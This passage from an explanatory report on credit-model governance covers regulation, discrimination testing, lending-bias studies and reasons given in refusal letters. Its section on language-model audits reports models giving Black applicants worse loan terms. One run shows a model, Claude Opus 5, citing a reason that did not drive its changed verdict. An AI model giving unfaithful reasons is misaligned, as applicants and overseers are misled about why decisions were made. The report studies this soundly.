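The lighter approach is defensible, because a small bank with one purchased scorecard has little use for rules that suit a bank with hundreds of models, and a separate validation department can still produce poor validations. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that the president of the American Bankers Association, the industry's trade body, welcomed the revision as "necessary, practical and actionable".

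The case is weaker from an applicant's point of view. In 2011 the agencies defined model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences", and in 2026 they narrowed this to adverse *financial* consequences. Both texts are mainly about harm to the bank, but the newer definition fits a wrongful refusal even less well, since most of that harm falls on the applicant. A bank's total assets are also a poor guide to how much harm its lending model can do. If 20 small banks buy the same faulty scorecard, each may consider its own risk modest while all of them turn away the same people.

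The narrower definition also means that a lender's fixed minimum income requirement is now explicitly outside the guidance, even though such a rule needs testing just as a model does. An ordinary logistic scorecard is presumably still covered, because the agencies say their principles apply to traditional statistical models.

### Generative and agentic AI

The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the 2026 guidance because they consider it new and fast-changing. Banks must use their general risk management to decide what controls such tools need. An opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that bankers have to sort out the problems themselves. The agencies planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI. In June 2026, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*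 reported, citing unnamed sources, that supervisors were meanwhile relying on existing frameworks, including the one for model risk.

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a separate framework for its examiners. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's summary, the OCC recognises a weakness in validating such systems at a single point in time. Their outputs can vary between runs and after a supplier's update, as in Han's tests, and editing the instructions can also change them. A bank could keep a fixed set of test files and run each one many times after every update. But the framework creates no new requirements for banks, so they don't have to do this.

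### Britain and the insurance regulators

Britain also limits the scope of its guidance, but by a different test. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, published *SS1/23* in 2023, and it took effect in May 2024. It applies only to firms with permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, so a specialist lender that decides every loan by model may fall outside it. Firms within its scope should apply it to every model that informs a business decision, including bought-in models and machine learning. Independent validation is one of its five principles, and a named senior manager should be responsible for the whole framework.

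US states regulate insurance, and their commissioners work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin, a standard text that each state can issue to its insurers. The bulletin confirms that existing insurance law applies to AI and sets out what regulators expect on governance, documentation, testing and suppliers, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus*. Roughly half the states have adopted it, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*.

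The bulletin describes what insurers should do, and the NAIC has been developing a tool for checking whether they do it. Twelve states piloted the tool in 2026. In papers from an August meeting, NAIC (2026) records a participant's view that the pilot was effective because the states worked well together, but this is not evidence that examiners found faulty models. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) describes the draft that the working group planned to present for adoption in mid-November. The draft advises examiners to pair their questions with requests for documents, so that they don't have to rely on an insurer's own account of how its controls work.

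Version 7.0 also lets examiners leave out some simpler methods, including fixed rules and generalised linear models (a family that includes logistic regression), on the grounds that insurers already submit these to the states when they file their rates. This reasoning is more convincing for prices than for claims. Even for prices, a filing shows how an insurer intends to charge, and someone still has to check later whether the model fits the insurer's current customers.

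The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, published an opinion on AI governance and risk management in August 2025. It explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. The Act classes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk, so the opinion mainly concerns other uses, such as motor pricing and claims handling. It calls for good data, records, explanations and human oversight, in proportion to the risk, but adds no legal requirements. Like the NAIC's bulletin, it covers more than validation and is less specific about statistical tests than the 2011 American guidance.

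### Validating an underwriter

The NAIC holds that the same insurance laws apply whether a person or an algorithm decides, but its evaluation tool covers only AI. American banking guidance also focuses on models. In a 2011 footnote, the Federal Reserve and OCC said that more qualitative approaches also needed rigorous control, but they did not explain how to provide it. The 2026 text leaves anything outside its definition of a model to the bank's general risk management.

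A bank that wanted to validate an underwriter as it validates a scorecard could start with blind re-underwriting. A colleague decides a sample of the underwriter's files again, including refusals, using the original evidence and without seeing the first decision. Like a noise audit, this measures agreement, so it would miss a bias that both underwriters share, such as distrust of the self-employed. The bank would learn more if it lent to a random half of the refused applicants whom the colleague would have accepted, and then tracked who repaid.

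The bank would also have to allocate files at random, since otherwise the underwriter who takes the hardest cases may look like the worst. Banks do not normally share out work this way. Senior staff get the large and doubtful loans, and branch staff serve customers they know. Banks could still allocate files at random among people with the same authority. The American car lender that Jansen and colleagues studied allocated files at random between its staff and its software, so the practical difficulties are not overwhelming.

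Outcome tracking means tracking how each underwriter's loans perform and comparing them with loans that colleagues approved in the same months, so that a recession doesn't count against her. The small number of loans per person is again a serious obstacle. Suppose the normal default rate is 5%, a weak underwriter's is 7%, and she approves 140 loans a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the bank needs about 1,000 of her loans, or seven years of her work. By then she may have changed jobs, and the lending policy will probably have changed too.

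There is little public evidence that lenders routinely do all of this. Reading a file a second time takes as long as the first, and the file may omit what the underwriter learned by talking to the applicant. Underwriters also change with experience, so last year's results may no longer hold. Staff may resent the exercise, particularly if a few unlucky loans can make a competent person look bad.

A more practical test would resemble the one developers run on a model before launch. The bank would give an underwriter 200 old files with known outcomes, 40 of them defaults, and ask her to write down a probability of default for each. It could then calculate her AUC and calibration as it would for a model. The files would all come from approved applicants, so selective labels would affect this test as well, and 200 files would measure her AUC only to within about 0.1. At half an hour a file, the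 test would take her two and a half weeks. That is expensive, but an underwriter may lend millions of pounds a year on her own authority.

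## Testing decisions for discrimination

Good ranking and calibration figures don't show whether an underwriter or a scorecard treats equally good applicants differently because of their race or sex. The right test depends on how the law defines discrimination.

### Treatment and impact

American law distinguishes two forms. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. A loan officer does this if she asks Black applicants for three payslips and white applicants for one, and a model does it if race is one of its inputs. Disparate impact means a neutral practice that harms a protected group disproportionately without sufficient justification. Suppose a bank makes no mortgages below $100,000. If Black buyers in its area tend to buy cheaper homes, the minimum shuts out more of them, although the bank applies it to everybody.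 (British and EU law draw a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination.)

Disparate impact entered American law through *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 case about an employer that required a high-school diploma or test scores for jobs that did not need them. An applicant claiming disparate impact has to identify the practice that causes a gap between groups, because the gap alone doesn't prove the claim. The lender can then show that the practice meets a legitimate business need. The applicant can still win by showing that another practice would meet that need just as well with a smaller gap. A bank that refuses small mortgages might argue that they cost more to administer than they earn, and lose because a modest fee would have covered the cost.

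People as well as models can produce a disparate impact, for example when an officer faithfully applies a bad rule. But proving disparate treatment usually requires proving intent. A model has no intentions, so an investigator has to look for those of the people who designed it or chose to use it.

### Testers and file reviews

The most direct way to test staff for discrimination is to send in matched pairs of testers. Two testers, one Black and one white, approach the same lender with the same income, debts and request, and each records what the staff offer. The National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC), an American advocacy group, runs tests of this kind.

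Suppose 100 pairs of testers, one white and one Black, visit a lender. In 74 pairs both testers get the same treatment, in 18 only the white tester gets a quote, and in 8 only the Black tester does. If race made no difference, chance would split the 26 unequal pairs at least this unevenly about 8% of the time. So 100 pairs of visits leave real doubt about whether this lender discriminates, and a single branch would rarely receive that many. Testers also usually stop before a formal application, because giving a bank false information can be a crime. They therefore learn how staff treat enquirers but not who gets a loan.

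Comparative file review tests for discrimination after people have applied. The reviewer picks refused applicants from one group who only just missed the criteria, finds approved applicants from another group who were no better qualified, and compares how much help each set received. For example, an officer may have asked a white applicant to explain a missed payment and accepted the explanation, but immediately refused a Black applicant with the same missed payment. Reviewers concentrate on marginal files because officers have the most discretion over them. The method works badly if the officer never asked the second applicant anything, because that omission itself makes the two files look different.

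### Regression, for staff and models

With enough cases, a bank can compare everybody at once by adding group membership to the logistic regression described earlier:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ + cG

Here p is the probability of approval, the x's are legitimate factors such as income and credit score, and G is 1 for applicants from the group in question and 0 for the rest. If c is clearly negative, members of that group are less likely to be approved than other applicants with the same recorded characteristics.

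The result of a discrimination test depends heavily on which factors the analyst includes. Leaving out credit history can make an even-handed officer look biased. Including a risk grade that the officer assigned herself can hide real bias, because she may have given one group worse grades.

Regression can also mislead when a model makes the decisions. If the analyst includes every input the model uses, c will be close to zero, because nothing else affects the score. That only confirms that the model did not use group membership directly. A more useful regression predicts actual defaults from the score and the group. If borrowers in group B default less often than borrowers in group A with the same score, the model overstates B's risk. This test also has the selective labels problem, because it covers only people who received loans.

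### Ratios, proxies and alternative models

The simplest test of a model divides one group's approval rate by another's. American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and some lenders have borrowed this threshold, though meeting it is not a safe harbour in credit law. The ratio is easy to misread. If a lender approves 99% of one group and 98% of another, the ratio is 0.99, but the second group is refused twice as often. The ratio also does not account for differences in risk between the groups.

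If the ratio is low, the bank can look for proxies, which are inputs that stand in for a protected characteristic. For example, a postcode may predict race as well as it predicts repayment. Analysts can test whether the inputs predict an applicant's race, then remove a suspect input and measure how accuracy and the gap between groups change.

To measure racial gaps in lending decisions, testers need to know applicants' race, which American lenders generally record for mortgages but not for car loans or credit cards. Where race isn't recorded, testers usually estimate it from surname and address, as the agencies did with Ally's borrowers. Suppose people with a certain surname are equally likely to be Black or white, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant is Black are then three to one, a probability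 of 75%. Mistakes in these estimates can make a gap look smaller or larger than it is.

A bank can also search for a less discriminatory model. Many different combinations of inputs predict default almost equally well, so developers fit a range of them and compare. In this invented example each model approves the same share of applicants overall:

| Model | AUC | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.780 | 0.84 |
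| Without postcode | 0.778 | 0.90 |
| Without postcode and education | 0.760 | 0.92 |

Dropping the postcode barely reduces accuracy and removes a good part of the gap, so the original model would be hard to defend. Dropping education as well reduces accuracy more and narrows the gap less, so somebody at the bank has to decide whether the improvement justifies the lost accuracy. If the developers try hundreds of models, the best ratio may be partly luck, so they should check it on applicants they haven't used before. A bank can't run the same kind of search with underwriters, because it can change their guidelines or training but can't create many versions of each underwriter and choose the fairest.

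### Fair scores and unequal overrides

Suppose the bank adopts the model with the ratio of 0.90, and 10,000 people from each of two groups apply. Officers then read the refusals and override some.

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio B/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by the model | 7,000 (70%) | 6,300 (63%) | 0.90 |
| Refused by the model | 3,000 | 3,700 | |
| Share of refusals overridden | 20% | 5% | 0.25 |
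| Approved by officers | 600 | 185 | |
| Finally approved | 7,600 (76%) | 6,485 (64.85%) | 0.85 |

The gap grows from 7 percentage points to just over 11, although the model has not changed. If officers had overridden 20% of refusals in both groups, 555 more people in group B would have been approved. B's approval rate would have been 70.4% and the ratio about 0.93, higher than the model's 0.90. A bank that tests only its model would report the 0.90 and miss the effect of the overrides.

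The officers might have a good explanation. Perhaps most of B's refused applicants scored far below the cut-off, while most of A's just missed it. The bank should compare override rates among applicants with similar scores. If officers still approve 20% of one group and 5% of the other, they need to explain why. The bank has to test the final decision to learn whether one group is at a disadvantage, and test each stage separately to learn where the disadvantage arises. The same applies where staff can adjust the price.

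### When leaving out race or sex widens the gap

*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows that keeping protected characteristics out of a model's inputs can make outcomes less fair when a biased person makes the final decision.

Suppose a loan officer believes that group B's default risk is 6 percentage points higher than A's among applicants with otherwise identical files, and the true difference is 1 point. A score that ignores group membership teaches her something about such applicants in general, but nothing about the difference between the groups, so she still adds her 6 points. If the score is calculated separately for each group, it gives her evidence against her belief. In the simplest version of the model, the difference she then applies is

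(1 − w) × believed difference + w × true difference

where w is the weight she gives to the data. It rises with the number of past cases behind the score and with her own uncertainty, and falls if individual outcomes vary a lot. With w at 0.8, she ends up at 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1, or 2 points.

| Score | Difference if applied automatically | Difference if the officer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the group | 0 points | 6 points |
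| Separate for each group | 1 point | 2 points |

So a better score makes automated decisions less equal but the officer's decisions more equal. This happens only if the officer knows which group the applicant belongs to, overestimates the difference between groups, and changes her mind when she sees evidence.

The experimental support is thin. In a preliminary online experiment, 1,241 participants made 14,248 guesses about other people's scores in a maths test. Women had in fact done slightly better than men. Participants who saw an average that ignored sex guessed that men had done better, and with separate averages for men and women this difference disappeared. But when Gillis and colleagues compared men and women of the same age and education, participants with the sex-blind average had rated them about equally, and the separate averages moved them further apart, in women's favour. Participants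 seem to have misjudged how education relates to scores among women, rather than to have marked down women as such. None of them was deciding on a loan. (The section on human review describes a European experiment on how people respond to biased advice.)

A US lender also can't simply adopt the remedy, because scoring applicants separately by race would be disparate treatment. In this model, hiding the applicant's group from the officer as well would remove the gap, though that is difficult when the file contains a name and an address. Gillis draws a more practical lesson for regulators in *Regulating for “humans-in-the-loop”*, an article for the corporate-governance institute ECGI: if the law requires a person to decide, it should also require tests of the person and the algorithm together.

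### What studies of lending have found

Comparing groups fairly is difficult because researchers seldom see everything the lender saw. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech era*, avoided this problem by using the way Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac price risk. These government-sponsored companies buy many American mortgages, take on the default risk and charge for it according to a published grid of credit scores and loan sizes relative to the home's value. Two borrowers in the same cell of the grid pose the same credit risk to the lender, so credit risk can't explain a difference in their interest rates.

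In a 2019 working paper on loans from 2009 to 2015, Black and Latino borrowers paid 7.9 hundredths of a percentage point more interest than other borrowers on loans to buy a home, or about $237 a year on a $300,000 loan. They paid 3.6 hundredths more on refinancing. Online lenders that priced by algorithm also charged these borrowers more, but the gap was about 40% smaller. In the published version, the online lenders' gap was similar to other lenders' on loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller only on some government-insured loans. The published version therefore gives weaker evidence that algorithms price more fairly.

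Interest is also only part of the price of a mortgage. In *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (2021), Bhutta and Hizmo studied government-insured loans using data on interest rates, fees and discount points (upfront payments that buy a lower rate). They too found racial gaps in interest rates, but differences in points offset them. Lenders offered everyone the same combinations of rates and points, and minority borrowers more often chose to pay less upfront and accept a higher rate. The loan records don't show whether staff steered them to that choice, but matched pairs of testers could help find out.

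The best evidence on approvals is *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2025) by Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo. They used confidential American data on applications from 2018 and 2019, including credit scores and the recommendations of automated underwriting systems that do not consider race. The software was less likely to recommend approving minority applicants, mainly because they had lower scores and borrowed more relative to their means. Recorded risk factors explained most of the gap in refusals. The remaining gap was 1 to 2 percentage points, at least some of which reflected risks that the lenders could see and the researchers couldn't.

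On average, then, mortgage officers added much less to the gap than the officers in the worked example. This is reassuring about disparate treatment at the approval stage, but it does not rule out disparate impact. The study treats credit scores and debt levels as legitimate reasons, while a disparate-impact claim concerns whether the lender could have used them in a less harmful way.

*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) examines the Paycheck Protection Program, under which private lenders made government-guaranteed loans to small firms during the pandemic. In a 2021 version of the study, Black-owned firms were 12.1 percentage points more likely than similar firms to get their loan from an online lender, and the gap was larger in areas with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their processing, their lending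 to Black-owned firms rose. This is good evidence that removing staff from routine processing can help. But lenders had no credit risk to judge under this programme, so the study shows little about automated scoring.

*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) tested loan examiners at a high-cost British lender for bias. Comparing two groups' average default rates can mislead. If an examiner approves everyone below a 13% risk of default, and most of group A are at 3% and most of group B at 10%, group B's loans will default more often even though both groups faced the same standard. The study therefore estimated the profit on loans to borderline applicants by comparing strict and lenient examiners, whom the lender assigned to applicants more or less at random. If examiners hold immigrants to a higher standard, the immigrants they only just approve should be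 more profitable than the non-immigrants they only just approve.

The study found bias against immigrant and older applicants when it measured outcomes by long-run profit, the lender's preferred measure. The bias disappeared under the short-run measure the lender used to evaluate its examiners. The examiners may have been doing what their employer rewarded, so changing the performance measure could achieve more than bias training.

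### Audits of language models

Researchers have used matched-pair tests on generative models, where testing is much cheaper than sending people to a bank. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) gave language models real American mortgage applications and changed only the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants, who needed credit scores about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval as white applicants. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions removed the approval gap and narrowed the interest rate gap.

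*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) tested five models as loan officers. When given a short description of the applicant, three of them produced racial gaps in interest rates of at least 0.131 percentage points, the gap an earlier study had found in human lending without adjusting for differences between borrowers. The gaps generally shrank when the models were given fuller financial details. But adjusting for such details also shrinks the gap in human lending, and four of the five models still had larger gaps than the adjusted human one.

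These were small models from 2024, and the prompts stated the applicant's race directly, which a real file would rarely do. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) uses a subtler signal. It builds 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applicants with identical finances, one with a typically Black name and the other with a typically white one. It also examines the mechanisms inside the model behind its decisions, since a model that looks even-handed in one test could give different results when someone rewords the instructions. But in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues tested models on applications for teaching jobs and found moderate race and sex differences that largely persisted across different application materials and ways of framing the task.

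All these audits test for disparate treatment, because they change only the group and keep the finances the same. A model could pass them all and still rely on postcodes. A bank that rents a generative tool to summarise files or draft recommendations should run each pair several times on its own files, or it may mistake random variation between runs for bias.

### The 2026 change to Regulation B

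The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out how to apply it. Since 1977 the regulation had recognised disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed this test in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and in effect since 21 July. The Bureau now reads the Act as covering neutral criteria only if somebody designs or applies them as proxies, intending to favour or disadvantage a protected group. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and stops for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes.

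The Bureau's main reason is the wording of the Act. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) points out that the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under laws that refer to consequences, such as the Fair Housing Act, which bans acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act only forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits. The old regulation relied on congressional committee reports, which in the Bureau's view can't make up for wording the Act lacks. The Bureau also worries that lenders who fear liability will take race into account when designing policies, or avoid new ones that would widen access to credit.

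Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change. Critics replied that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs*. They also pointed out that the Court allowed disparate-impact claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act on property loans that doesn't mention effects either. The Bureau answers that this section exempts property appraisers, which would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination, and that the credit law has no such exemption. That is a serious argument, but the Bureau concedes that the Court explained its reading of the section only briefly, so a judge could reasonably rule for either side.

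The critics have the better policy case where models are concerned. Consumer Reports (2025) argued that as underwriting becomes more automated, neutral criteria are more likely to reproduce old inequalities. A test based on intention works better for judging a prejudiced loan officer than a scorecard that nobody meant to be unfair. Developers do have to look at race when they search for a less discriminatory model, which is the Bureau's concern, but the model they choose need not use an applicant's race to decide. Opponents complained that the Bureau had given no examples of lenders misusing race to avoid liability. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, the Bureau said it lacked the data to quantify how much the rule would reduce lenders' compliance burden and legal exposure.

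Two lawsuits seek to overturn the new rule. Housing groups and two companies filed the first in Washington on 27 May 2026. According to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, both companies sell analysis or software to lenders, and one specialises in reducing bias in credit models, so they have a commercial interest in the old rule. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the new rule while the case proceeds, and Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts development association filed the second lawsuit in Boston on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement for the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which helps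 represent them.

### What still applies

Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court upheld such claims in 2015. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but that would not undo the ruling. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* notes that the Fair Housing Act also covers home-equity loans and loans for repairs. For car loans, cards and personal loans, borrowers have to rely on state law or persuade a court that the Bureau has misread the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. California, New York and Massachusetts are among the states with strong laws.

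Lenders may still estimate applicants' race to monitor their own results. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* advises them to keep doing so, since states and private plaintiffs can still sue. A bank that offers both mortgages and car loans in several states therefore has good reason to keep testing for disparate impact, much more than a lender that makes only car loans in a state with weak fair-lending law. Federal supervision has also become lighter. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the OCC has removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred upcoming fair-lending examinations.

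By contrast, a 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, such as credit histories or shopping habits, or models built on them, in ways that discriminate unfairly. Unfair discrimination includes disproportionate harm to a protected group beyond what the data's relationship to insurance losses and costs can explain. Since November 2023 life insurers have had to maintain a system for governing and testing their use of such data and models, and in 2025 the state extended the requirement to motor and health insurers.

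In September 2023, Colorado published a draft regulation with a numerical test for racial discrimination in life insurance. Insurers would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then use regression to compare approvals and premiums across racial groups, adjusting for factors such as age and tobacco use. If they found a statistically significant gap of at least 5 percentage points in approvals, or 5% in premiums, they would have to find out which outside data caused it. This test is more precise than an instruction to avoid bias, but it would not require insurers to investigate a 4.9-point gap in approvals.

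In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. She alleged that its model had used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that a separate rule had automatically refused people without at least a green card. She also alleged that the company had not tested its models for disparate impact and had trained them on arbitrary decisions by its own underwriters.

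The case ended in a settlement, without a court finding, but it shows why Earnest needed to test its underwriters' decisions as well as its software. A review of the underwriters' files might have exposed the arbitrary decisions before Earnest trained the model on them, and a trial run without the college default rate would have shown how that rate affected each group. The settlement required Earnest to set up regular fair-lending tests and controls for its models. The attorney general relied on state consumer-protection law as well as the federal Act, so the change to Regulation B does not prevent her from bringing a similar case. She also alleged that Earnest had given some applicants inaccurate reasons for refusing them.

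## Giving the applicant reasons

An applicant who receives the wrong reason for a refusal may spend months fixing something that didn't cause it. She may also overlook an error in her credit file that did. Even an honest lender can mislead her, because "explanation" can mean at least three things:

- **How the system works in general.** The lender scores card balances, missed payments and length of credit history, and refuses anyone below a pass mark.
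- **What drove this decision.** This applicant lost most of her points on card balances.
- **What the applicant could change.** She would pass if she halved those balances.

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant a loan mainly because of a bankruptcy four years ago. She can't undo the bankruptcy, but she might qualify for a smaller loan. The lender needs to tell her about both, so that she can check whether the bankruptcy record is correct and apply for the smaller loan.

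Advice on what to change can also go wrong. The lender may have a new model by the time the applicant reapplies, and one change can affect several of the model's inputs. If she closes an unused credit card, her balances will take up a larger share of her remaining credit limit, which may lower her score.

### Reasons from a scorecard

A scorecard gives points for each factor and adds them up. In this example the lender approves anyone with at least 90 points:

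| Factor | Points scored | Maximum | Points lost | Average of applicants who just passed | Shortfall against that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use (share of card limits in use) | 20 | 55 | 35 | 28 | 8 |
| Missed payments | 15 | 40 | 25 | 35 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 40 | 10 | 27 | −3 |
| Total | 65 | 135 | 70 | 90 | 25 |

The applicant lost the most points on credit use and missed payments, so these are the principal reasons for the refusal. The lender's software turns each into a reason code, a standard phrase such as "balances too high compared with credit limits". The applicant was 25 points short, so full marks on either factor, but not on length of history, would have been enough.

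But few applicants get full marks on anything. Compared with people who just passed, this applicant lost far more marks on missed payments than on credit use, so the order of the two reasons reverses. If she treats the letter as a list of priorities, she would pay down her cards under the first ordering, but keep up her payments and wait under the second. The official commentary on Regulation B, which also governs refusal notices, allows lenders to compare an applicant with those who just passed or with all applicants, or to use other methods that produce substantially similar results.

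### Shapley values

In many machine-learning models, the effect of one input depends on the others, so no input has a fixed number of points to subtract. Developers often use Shapley values instead. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. Here they divide the gap between the applicant's estimated risk and a typical applicant's among the model's inputs.

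The calculation reveals the applicant's details to the model one at a time and notes how much each one changes the estimate. It repeats this for every possible order and takes the average. In symbols, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. There are n inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's estimate when it is given the applicant's values for the inputs in S and typical values for the rest. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

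Suppose the typical estimate is 6%. High credit use alone raises it to 10%, missed payments alone to 9%, and both together to 18%. If credit use comes first, it adds 4 points and missed payments add 8. If missed payments come first, they add 3 and credit use adds 9. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 6.5 points for credit use and 5.5 for missed payments, which add up to the full 12-point gap. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion sets of inputs, so software uses approximations or shortcuts suited to the type of model.

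### Why two methods can name different reasons

Suppose another model has one input for missed payments in the past year and another for missed payments in the past two years. It adds 6 points of risk if either input is bad, but no more if both are, and it adds 4 points for high credit use. An applicant with all three problems has an estimated risk of 16%, and the bank refuses her. Three reasonable methods give different accounts:

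| Method | Missed payments, one year | Missed payments, two years | Credit use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each input | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Shapley value with the two payment inputs grouped | 6 for the pair | | 4 |
| Change one input at a time | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Credit use is the main reason for the refusal when each input has its own Shapley value, but missed payments are the main reason when the two payment inputs are grouped. Changing one input at a time gives missed payments no weight, because when one payment input is changed, the other still produces the full penalty. All three calculations are arithmetically correct, but grouping seems best for a letter, since the applicant thinks of her missed payments as one problem.

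If the software chooses a typical value for each missing input separately, it may run the model on a 19-year-old with 20 years of credit history, and the output may be meaningless. If it uses only values that fit the inputs already revealed, it can give weight to an input that the model ignores but that is correlated with one the model uses. A lender that named such an input in its letter would be giving a false reason.

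FinRegLab (2026), a research organisation, describes checking how reliable an explanation technique is in the setting where the lender will use it. One check is to take 1,000 refused applications, replace the inputs named as reasons with values typical of approved applicants, and count how many refusals become approvals. If replacing random inputs changes almost as many decisions, the stated reasons are of little use.

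A generative model can write reasons for its answer, but those reasons may not describe what produced it. In one of Han's runs, Claude Opus 5 departed from its usual verdict and cited a missed payment. The same missed payment was in the file in every other run, so it can't explain the difference.

### How reliable are people's reasons?

People can also sincerely give reasons that did not drive their choices. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but in three of the 15 rounds used sleight of hand to give participants the face they had rejected. Participants noticed only about 13% of these switches at the time. In the other cases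 they explained a choice they had not made, and one participant mentioned earrings that only the rejected woman wore.

This effect is called choice blindness. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2013) found it in pension choices, where the 100 participants noticed no more than about 37% of the switches.

Another experiment is closer to a loan officer's work. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, asked participants to assess a man and a woman for the job of police chief, one streetwise and the other well educated. Participants tended to treat whichever strength the man had as more important for the job. The bias disappeared when they committed to the criteria before learning the candidates' sex.

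These experiments show that sincerity is poor evidence of accuracy, but they don't show how often loan officers give false reasons. None of the participants was a loan officer applying a written policy to figures in a file, and an officer would probably notice if somebody swapped two applicants' accounts. Uhlmann and Cohen's result also suggests a simple remedy, which is to have officers write down, before they open the file, what would justify an exception.

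### What a credit file can prove

A credit file can show what evidence the officer had, when she decided and what reason she recorded. This is sometimes enough to disprove the reason. If she wrote "income not verified" and the file contains payslips that arrived a week earlier, her reason is wrong. A note she wrote before the decision is better evidence of her reasons than one she added after a complaint.

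A loan officer's other files can show whether she applies a reason consistently. Suppose she refused a self-employed woman for having only two years of accounts, but approved nine of 12 other applicants who also had two years. The stated reason can't be the whole explanation. The rest might be a legitimate difference between the businesses or prejudice, and the file may not show which. Even a consistent record doesn't prove that the stated reason caused the refusal, because the officer may have disliked the applicant and then found a rule that fitted.

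Legal 500 argues that a corporate lending file should show that someone who understood the borrower made the decision. A good memorandum explains why the loan makes sense, which risks matter and what reduces them. This standard is sensible, but generative tools make it easier to pretend to meet it. An officer can decide on instinct and have a tool write a persuasive case for approving or refusing the loan. The bank would learn more about the officer's reasoning from a short note the officer writes before anyone drafts the memorandum.

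### What American lenders must say

US law requires an adverse action notice when a lender refuses credit or worsens its terms. Under Regulation B, the lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses a consumer, it must either state its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days. The reasons it gives must be specific and include the principal ones. This duty also covers decisions made with AI, as NCLC (2026) told Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee.

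A lender must do more than tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards. But according to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

The lender must give reasons whether a person or a machine made the decision, but the source of the reasons differs. If the lender refused the applicant based on a scorecard, it must name factors that were actually scored, and if an officer refused her, it must name factors the officer actually reviewed. If her score fell in a middle band and an underwriter then refused her, the reasons must come from both stages. The lender must also disclose a principal reason even if the applicant may not understand how it relates to repayment.

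The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) explained how these rules apply to AI in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022) states that a lender must give specific reasons even if its model is too complex for it to identify them easily. The second circular (CFPB, 2023) states that lenders cannot rely on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms when the listed reasons are not the true ones. For example, if a model refused somebody because of her occupation, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason. A lender that cut a card limit because of how the customer spent money would probably have to say more than "purchasing history".

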